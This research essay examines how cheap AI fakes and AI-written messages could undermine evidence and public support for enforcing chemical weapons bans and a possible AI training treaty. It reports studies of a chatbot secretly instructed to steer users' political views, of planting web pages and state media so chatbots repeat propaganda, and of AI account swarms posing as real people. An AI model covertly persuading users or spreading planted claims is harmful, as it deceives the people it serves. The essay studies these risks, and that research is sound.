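Writing and pictures have become much cheaper to produce since the Syrian campaign. RT once struggled to find fluent English speakers, but the operators of DC Weekly had AI translate Russian state media into English. The pictures said to show a White Helmets studio came from a real film, so anyone could trace them, whereas a generated picture has no original to find. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI use in India and Taiwan, similarly found that AI helped more with working faster across languages and formats and avoiding detection than with deceiving people.

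People still use recycled footage because it costs nothing and looks real. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) found old clips from Lebanon and Gaza mixed with fake material. Four days later, Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) covered a genuine clip that was six years old.

AI does much less to replace coerced witnesses such as Tawfik Diab, whom foreigners could meet and question. An invented doctor in a video could deny an attack, but inspectors could not interview him, and his supposed colleagues would know that he did not exist. A video also could not have changed the OPCW's samples from Douma. A government still has to control the town, the witnesses or the gas cylinders to interfere with that kind of evidence.

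A campaign also needs messengers people already have reason to trust. The two OPCW dissenters had worked at the organisation, a credential AI could not have given them. AI can forge a leaked document, but the OPCW could say it was fake, which it could not do with Ian Henderson's assessment.

People who make false evidence also still need an audience. The yacht story spread further once members of Congress repeated it, and the fake radar images drew close to a million views on an established newspaper's account. Trump's clip of Kharg Island became international news because a president posted it.

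## Why does real evidence lose force when fakes are common?

Cheap fakes can weaken genuine evidence even when they deceive nobody. People trust video partly because it used to be slow and expensive to fake. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that videos will carry less information once deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things that never happened) are cheap and easy to make.

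Fallis compares how likely a video would be to exist if the event it shows had happened and if it had not. A video of a gas attack is informative if it is much more likely to appear after a real attack than without one. If the same video would probably appear either way, watching it gives almost no reason to believe the attack happened, however vivid it is.

*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) restates the argument with Fallis's example of two snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and brightly coloured, and some harmless king snakes look much like them. Where only coral snakes live, the colouring is a reliable sign of venom. Where king snakes are also common, a predator learns less from the colouring, although the coral snakes have not changed. In the same way, a genuine video loses value as evidence because other people can make convincing fakes. Harris adds that the likelihood of fakes is enough to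 threaten knowledge, even if none exist.

### A worked example

Suppose a government hears that a state has broken a chemical weapons ban, and thinks the report is as likely to be true as false, which means odds of 1 to 1. Then a video appears that seems to show the violation. The chance of such a video appearing is 80 per cent if the violation is real, but only 2 per cent if it is not, because staging a convincing scene is difficult. The video is therefore 40 times likelier if the violation is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio, giving odds of 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98 per cent that the report is true.

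Suppose cheap fakes raise the chance of a fake video from 2 per cent to 40 per cent. The video is then only twice as likely to appear if the violation is real as if it is not, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability of a violation is 67 per cent. A government that wants to be 90 per cent sure before imposing sanctions would have acted on the video before but would not now, even if the video is genuine. For that government, the video is enough by itself only while the chance of a fake stays below about 9 per cent.

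An independent physical sample can make up for this loss. If inspectors find traces of a nerve agent in the soil, and this finding is 20 times more likely when the violation is real, the odds of a violation rise from 2:1 to 40:1 and belief returns to 98 per cent. The sample is independent only if a person who faked the video could not also have planted it. If the group that filmed the scene also collected the soil, one deception could explain both. This is why it mattered that the investigators of the Khan Sheikhoun attack had to rely on samples collected by other people.

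More videos strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. Videos from five strangers filming on different streets would be strong evidence even when fakes are common. If each video doubles the odds that a violation occurred, five raise them from even to 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. But somebody who can generate one fake can easily generate five. If all five videos come from one source, the chance of seeing them without a violation is still about 40 per cent, so the probability of a violation stays at about 67 per cent, however many accounts repost them.

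| Evidence | Odds that the violation is real | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| One video, fakes rare | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| One video, fakes common | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Five videos from one source, fakes common | about 2 to 1 | about 67% |
| Five independent videos, fakes common | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| One video and an independent sample, fakes common | 40 to 1 | 98% |

Fakes also make it harder for an innocent state to clear its name. The absence of a video lowers belief in its guilt from 50 per cent to 17 per cent when fakes are rare, but only to 25 per cent when they are common.

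These probabilities are only illustrations, and the 40 per cent would be the hardest to estimate in a real case. It depends on motive as well as price, since few people fake a violation unless they gain from it. Assad's defenders asked "who benefits?" because rebels could hope that a gas attack would prompt American missile strikes on his government. In the example, this amounts to arguing that the chance of a staged video had always been much higher than 2 per cent. Cheap AI makes this argument more plausible, and those who make it don't have to show that any particular video is fake.

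The chance of being fooled also depends on the viewer's skill at spotting fakes. An investigator who catches three fakes in four, and never rejects a genuine video, has a 10 per cent chance of encountering a fake and failing to catch it. After seeing the video, she is 89 per cent confident, while a member of the public who cannot spot fakes is 67 per cent confident, though both have reasoned correctly. An ally of the accused state may demand 99 per cent certainty, a standard the video would not have met even before fakes became common.

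### Recordings and honest witnesses

Investigators who cannot rely on video may turn to witnesses, but the loss of trust in recordings can make witnesses less reliable too. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings support the practice of taking people's word for things. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie directly. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry.

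Rini thinks recordings matter even more for the lies they prevent. People who describe a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, so they have a reason to be truthful and careful even if they are not especially honest. Fakes weaken that reason, because a liar who is contradicted by a recording can say the recording is fake. In 2018 a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it through his own body. The public did not believe him and he soon had to resign, but today he could claim that the voice was an AI clone.

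Rini's argument applies best to people who are free to choose what they say, such as officials and a government's foreign supporters, who risk only their reputations. It applies less well to the Douma medics whom Syrian officers questioned, because they had more to fear from the officers than from a recording that might contradict them.

### Will people stop trusting video?

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in a video but doubt that the threat is serious. They note that many animal signals persist even though some animals cheat. A signal tends to stay reliable if the sender and receiver want the same thing, if it is harder to fake than to send honestly, or if cheats are punished. They find similar protections in photography. News organisations punish photographers who doctor pictures, for example,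 and a convincing deepfake took skill, equipment and a lot of footage when they wrote. They add that trusting a signal can make sense even when most examples are fake, as long as mistakes do little harm, as when someone believes a fake video of a funny cat.

These protections are weak in a dispute over a weapons ban because the accused state and its accusers want opposite things, and no authority reliably punishes a government for posting a fake. A mistake could also lead to sanctions or missile strikes against an innocent country. Fakes have become much easier to make since 2022, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that photographs could lose their force if honest and dishonest ones became equally easy to make.

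They also argue that fakes cannot drive out real pictures altogether, because fakers need the public to trust pictures, just as a harmless snake that looks venomous benefits from its colouring only if predators avoid venomous snakes. This holds for fakers who want to be believed, but a government accused of a real atrocity may be happy if nobody believes any picture.

Habgood-Coote (2023) gives a better reason for optimism in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*. He argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise the role social norms play in making recordings trustworthy, and notes that people were manipulating photographs long before AI. On this view, the 40 per cent in the worked example might apply to an anonymous clip but not to footage that an inspector shot and kept under a strict chain of custody. In Syria, though, the first pictures usually came from residents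 and rescuers.

### The liar's dividend

In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a wrongdoer gets when the existence of fakes makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. Assad had already used this tactic in 2017, when he tried to discredit an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how the dividend could work at the International Criminal Court. A commander who appears in a video giving an unlawful order might say that the audio was cloned, and a state might say that footage of abused detainees is fabricated. Such a claim can be useful even if it does not persuade the judges, because it could, for instance, force prosecutors to spend months proving that a file is genuine.

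In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether the tactic works on the public. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or called the story fake, in words the researchers had written. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

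The claims worked against written stories. Across the four experiments, they raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable towards the politician.

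The claims mostly failed against video, producing no significant gain in three of four tests. The exception was the version that blamed opponents, which produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not tell why it worked then and not in 2021. The midterm elections had just taken place, which may have strengthened party loyalty, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent. If familiarity with deepfakes was the reason, the tactic should work better now, because far more people have seen convincing AI video.

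It is less clear whether participants believed the claims. The first four experiments found no consistent effect on belief in the scandal. The fifth used a more direct question, whether the politician had really made the remark. Of the people who saw no response, 44 per cent thought so, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who read a false claim. The claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with no response.

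Another of the five experiments, with 2,996 people, compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology, but only 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claiming misinformation may therefore add little to a plain denial, which Syria mostly relied on. The experiments also concerned embarrassing remarks by American politicians, and people may judge a denial of a massacre differently.

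Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians shown in a genuine, damaging video were rated much better when the video was called a deepfake than when they apologized. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1, while those who read the apology rated both at about 3.0. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

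Much of this difference may come from the apology, which admitted the offence. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so their experiment cannot show whether the false claim helped the politicians or the apology hurt them. Only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings came from participants believing the video was fake. Still, participants were surprisingly unsure about the video. Even those who read one politician's apology gave an average answer of 4.1 when asked whether the clip was manipulated, on a scale where 4 meant undecided.

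General talk about deepfakes can also create doubt, even when nobody has called a particular video fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of somebody apparently confessing to wrongdoing. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to call this video fake, but they judged the person less guilty. That doubt was justified because the confession was false. The same reaction to a real confession would benefit the wrongdoer, but the experiments did not test that.

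### Graves in Minab, blood in Tehran

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. According to Alimardani and Rigot, later checks confirmed that the photograph was genuine.

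The Iranian government had spent decades dismissing evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, and now its opponents used the same argument against it. People who distrusted the foreign minister had good reason to, so they would have started out thinking the picture was unlikely to be real, and the possibility of AI gave them a simple explanation for a picture they did not want to believe. Alimardani and Rigot do not report how many people accepted the accusation, but they stress that bereaved families had to prove that their children's deaths were real.

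The January killings of protesters in Iran were real, but few genuine pictures of them existed. Guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had protest footage. Several photographs that reached WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, showed only blood on a pavement in Shiraz, because raising the phone any higher risked being seen. An AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran makes such pictures easier to dismiss, and its exposure as a fake gives the government an example to cite. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake gave the Iranian government what it needed to call all records of the killings suspect. They do not quote an official who used it that way, so they show how the damage could happen without measuring it.

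People can also deliberately make a real photograph look fake. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital, then circulated the picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-made. An obvious fake served this purpose better than a convincing one. Open-source investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version continued to circulate.

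### Deterrence when blame is uncertain

Doubt about evidence also lowers the penalty that a potential violator expects. Suppose the government still wants to be 90 per cent sure, and inspectors always look for a sample. They find one in 60 per cent of cases where the violation is real and 3 per cent where it is not, which keeps the ratio of 20 to 1. While fakes are rare, a video is enough for punishment even if the inspectors find nothing, because belief stays at 94 per cent. A violator therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being punished. Once fakes are common, the government needs both the video and the sample, and the chance falls to 48 per cent. If the penalty is 10 units, the expected penalty drops from 8 to 4.8, so a violation worth 6 units to the violator becomes worthwhile.

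This calculation treats each violator separately. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that uncertain blame also links potential violators to one another. Its model, built with cyberattacks in mind, has several potential attackers and one defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it, then decides whether to retaliate. The defender may miss an attack, see one that did not happen or blame the wrong party. It gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one.

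Baliga and colleagues' main result is that one aggressive attacker encourages the others. If one country attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every attack and everybody else less. The others then face a lower risk of retaliation, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea's earlier hacking already made it a plausible culprit. The model also predicts that attackers will more often imitate states that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to identify.

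In Syria, the Islamic State's real chemical attacks similarly made it easier for Russia to blame armed groups for attacks by Assad's forces. Baliga and colleagues also note that a guilty state can pretend to be the victim of someone else's imitation, as it does when it claims that an attack was staged. Fakes make that pretence easier to support.

Better attribution does not always improve deterrence in the model. Deterrence improves when there are fewer false alarms, when more attacks are detected without making the culprit harder to identify, and when an attack is missed instead of blamed on the wrong country. But detecting more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify can weaken deterrence, because each suspect can hide among the others. Seeking too much certainty can also weaken it. Suppose the chance of a fake video is 8 per cent, so that a video alone makes the government 91 per cent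 sure of a violation and it acts. If it waits for a soil sample and the inspectors find none, its belief falls to 80 per cent and it does nothing. The extra test protects innocent states, but it cuts a real violator's chance of punishment from 80 to 48 per cent.

The model is theoretical and assumes a single defender who decides alone and wants to punish only the guilty. The Security Council, where some members have vetoes, works very differently. Another of the model's results is still relevant to treaties. Deterrence improves if the defender commits in advance to how it will respond to each kind of evidence, which in some cases means a milder response when blame is especially unclear. Governments had made no such commitment over Syria.

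## Can AI-made messages weaken public support for enforcement?

Sanctions can raise prices at home and air strikes can start a wider war, so elected governments usually want some public support before they punish another country. A denial campaign can reduce that support by persuading people to stop believing the violation happened, by posting so much that they stop paying attention, or by giving politicians and commentators doubts to repeat. Most experiments test persuasion because it is the easiest of the three to study.

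### Winning the argument

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 and showed them short articles on some of six subjects. One of the claims was that the United States had faked reports of Syrian chemical weapons to justify attacking an air base. Some articles came from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the others.

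Among people who had not read an article on a subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with its main claim. Agreement rose to 47.4 per cent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who read GPT-3's version. When a fluent English speaker improved GPT-3's instructions and picked the best of three attempts, agreement reached 52.7 per cent. These figures are averages across the six subjects, and they measure the effect of one article soon after reading, before the reader has heard any reply.

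Newer models can also persuade people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something non-political did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers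 raised them by about 7 pence.

AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could rarely tell which claims were false.

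That would suit a denial campaign, because a disputed attack like Douma raises dozens of small technical points to argue about, such as the shape of a crater or the handling of a soil sample. An inspector needs far longer to check a claim than an AI needs to write one.

AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. How much this decline matters depends on how soon governments decide. The House of Commons voted eight days after the Ghouta attack, when a recent conversation would still have had most of its effect, but the OPCW suspended Syria's rights three years after Douma.

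### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of AI arguments that users hadn't asked for. They built a chatbot service, recruited 3,160 American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the subject.

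The eight weeks moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, although a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

This does not contradict the AI's victory over the debaters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to sit through the message, so they measured only acceptance. In ordinary use, the secretly instructed chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

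The rarity of the persuasive messages was only part of the explanation. Among people who received at least one, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect less than a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is a weak argument, and longer or more frequent remarks would be easier to notice. Users were already more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it, than people with the ordinary version.

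A denial campaign would probably also find few relevant conversations in which to persuade people. The United States fought a war with Iran in 2026, yet only 0.7 per cent of conversations on the service were about it. A disputed inspection of a data centre would presumably interest even fewer people. But people do ask chatbots about the news, and when someone asks whether an attack was staged, a propagandist doesn't have to find a way to raise the subject.

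### Propaganda written for chatbots

A government can try to influence a chatbot it does not control by publishing text for it to draw on. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter the network out of its training data, reports that the network's main aim seems to have been to reach AI models, not human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

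Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, think that figure is too high. They say NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and included in its count some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Russian false claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim, and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site, usually while rejecting the claim or calling it unverified.

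Almost all the references came from narrow questions about details that appeared only on Pravda sites, including some questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than the number of articles.

A propagandist can exploit a data void with little effort, however. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, chose 56 thinly covered subjects, published one page on each and asked three chatbots about them. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of answers, usually as a cited source, and the chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8 per cent of the content they cited or used. The experiment assumes that somebody has already prompted the user to ask about the subject. The 31 per cent figure counts every answer in which the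 page appeared, while the 5 per cent figure counts only answers that supported a false claim, so the two results are compatible.

Guerra and colleagues list ways to exploit a void, of which breaking news is the most relevant to a treaty violation. Until inspectors reported on an attack like the one in Douma, a chatbot would have little to draw on except the accusation, the denial and whatever anyone had prepared in advance.

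The British think tank Demos tested more lurid claims and found more failures. It questioned five models about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6 per cent of answers endorsed the stories, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. 52 per cent rejected or debunked them in some way, and most of the rest discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT.

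Other audits count only citations. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that chatbots cited Russian state-controlled outlets in nearly one in five answers about the war in Ukraine, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. An answer may cite an outlet while rebutting it, so this figure doesn't show how many users came away with a false belief.

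Propaganda can also enter a model during training, where users can't see the source. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model extra training on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, they also found that commercial chatbots asked in the country's own language were more favourable to governments with more control over the media. They believe the influence so far is unintentional. State media is plentiful and free to copy, while many good publishers restrict access.

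English web data has some protection from state media because so much else is written in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that all state media together made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages. The share of those state-media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. State media had more influence when a model looked it up to answer a question. In tests on territorial disputes, giving a model one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

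### Crowds that do not exist

The most alarming forecasts concern networks of AI accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They expect swarms to join online communities and create a false impression that most people agree. After a chemical attack, for example, hundreds of AI accounts posing as unconnected residents, nurses and veterans could express the same doubt in different words.

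The parts of such a system exist, but its effect on opinion is a projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of risks in Africa, notes that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. The best evidence on older networks suggests that they had little influence. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that detected no effect on opinions or turnout from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content. They argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human trolls. It is less clear that AI helps propagandists reach people who do not already agree with them.

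Recent operations suggest that AI-made messages often do not weaken public support. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a network, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. This is the closest known case to a covert campaign over an AI agreement, since it concerned how much computing power the United States should build. The campaign achieved almost nothing, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in drawing attention to foreign opposition to them, though many of the critics are real Americans.

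OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a single batch of AI-written posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the use of AI probably did not cause the difference, and pointed to other factors such as popularity.

None of this research measures whether a flood of posts tires people out. Interest in Douma on Twitter soon faded, but attention to most news fades too. A campaign meant only to make people lose interest might not need many readers for any one post, so low engagement is weaker evidence that it failed than it would be for a campaign meant to persuade.

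### From doubt to opposition

The persuasion experiments above measured beliefs, policy views and donations. None tested whether people would support sanctions or force after the accused government denied an attack, or whether they would support enforcing an AI agreement. Any estimate of the effect on support for enforcement therefore also depends on how far doubting a violation leads people to oppose the penalty.

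Suppose that half of the people who think a state is guilty support sanctions, and a fifth of those who doubt its guilt do too. An article that lowers belief in its guilt by 20 points, about the size of the effect that Goldstein and colleagues found, would lower support for sanctions among its readers by 6 points (20 per cent of the 30-point gap in support between believers and doubters). If one person in ten reads it, national support falls by 0.6 points. These figures are illustrative, but polls on the Syrian attacks suggest that the gap may be small, because many people who blamed Assad still opposed strikes.

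Governments that want enforcement can use AI-made messages too. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in experiments in four countries, and could push them either way. But an accused government has an advantage because it only needs people to remain unsure.

### How many doubters are enough?

Public opinion may matter less to enforcement than the attention it gets suggests. Theresa May ordered the British strikes of April 2018 although more Britons opposed a missile attack than supported one. Few voters follow the OPCW, so its delegates could suspend Syria without worrying about the next election. If leaders are willing to act against public opinion, a campaign that shifts it by a point or two will not stop them.

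The rival view is that a campaign needs to persuade only a few people, if they are the right ones. That holds for close votes and small bodies, but a few doubters are far too few when a large majority already agrees. Seven MPs changing sides would have reversed the Commons vote of 2013. In the OPCW's 41-seat Executive Council, where a contested decision needs 28 votes, 14 governments can block it by abstaining. But to defeat the suspension of Syria's rights in the full Conference in 2021, 20 of its 87 supporters would have had to vote no, or 58 of them to abstain.

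Legislators also differ from the people in persuasion experiments because they have staff, party leaders and sometimes intelligence briefings. Those who already oppose a penalty don't need persuading, but they do need a respectable source to cite. AI can help supply one by making a fake or obscure institute look active and scholarly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that the campaign covered several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences, which the data centre posts did not.

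Syria's defenders did much the same without AI when they cited Swedish Doctors for Human Rights. After Tulsi Gabbard's announcement about foreign laboratories, Russia could cite a senior official without needing a mass audience.

The view that a few doubters are enough fits these cases better than the fear of mass persuasion does, but nobody has shown that such material changed a legislator's vote on enforcement. AI could most plausibly matter if a vote is as close as the one David Cameron lost and is held within days of an attack, before inspectors have published anything that a wavering member could cite in reply.

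## What evidence would an AI treaty rest on, and how could it be denied?

As of December 2026, no agreement between governments on AI limits the size of the models a country may train or provides for inspectors. To enforce such a limit, governments would have to rely on power readings, chip records and computer logs, and no international body has experience judging a state on that kind of evidence.

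### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have mostly agreed to talk about AI. After Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first session held while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

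The two governments describe these talks differently. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and told reporters that the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese list of results uses "AI". After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint" and reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into its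 definition. A government accused of crossing one of these guardrails could reply, with some justification, that the guardrail had never been defined.

The pledge on military decisions has a similar problem. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said more narrowly that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A small strike that a machine chose by itself would break the broad version but not the narrow one. The pledge appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to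 keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

Rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a little further along. On 21 November the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding text, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia alone. Checking such a rule would be hard, because a drone that needs its operator's approval to fire and one that doesn't may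 differ only in their software.

One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report to one another on what they have done to carry it out. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

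Limits on AI training are still only proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue about risk as an arms control negotiation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. The American government has shown little interest in anything like this. In September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the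 Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants the two governments to discuss slowing down. A way to check whether China had paused would weaken his argument.

### How a limit on training could be checked

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw on published research and 18 expert interviews to work out how such checks might operate. They propose counting compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for months. Chips take up more space than data or algorithms and have fewer innocent uses than electricity, so inspectors can account for them with less intrusion.

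Each country would declare its large groups of chips and what it used them for. Inspectors would have to establish four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that the country had no undeclared large data centres. A violator would cheat in whichever way inspectors were most likely to miss, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest check. If three of the checks would each catch a cheat 95 per cent of the time and the fourth 40 per cent, a careful cheat has a 40 per cent chance of being caught.

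The six main sources of evidence in this scheme are security features inside the chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle support all four checks by itself, so inspectors could rely on the others if one failed. Satellite images are only a supplement, because finding a data centre does not establish what its owners do in it.

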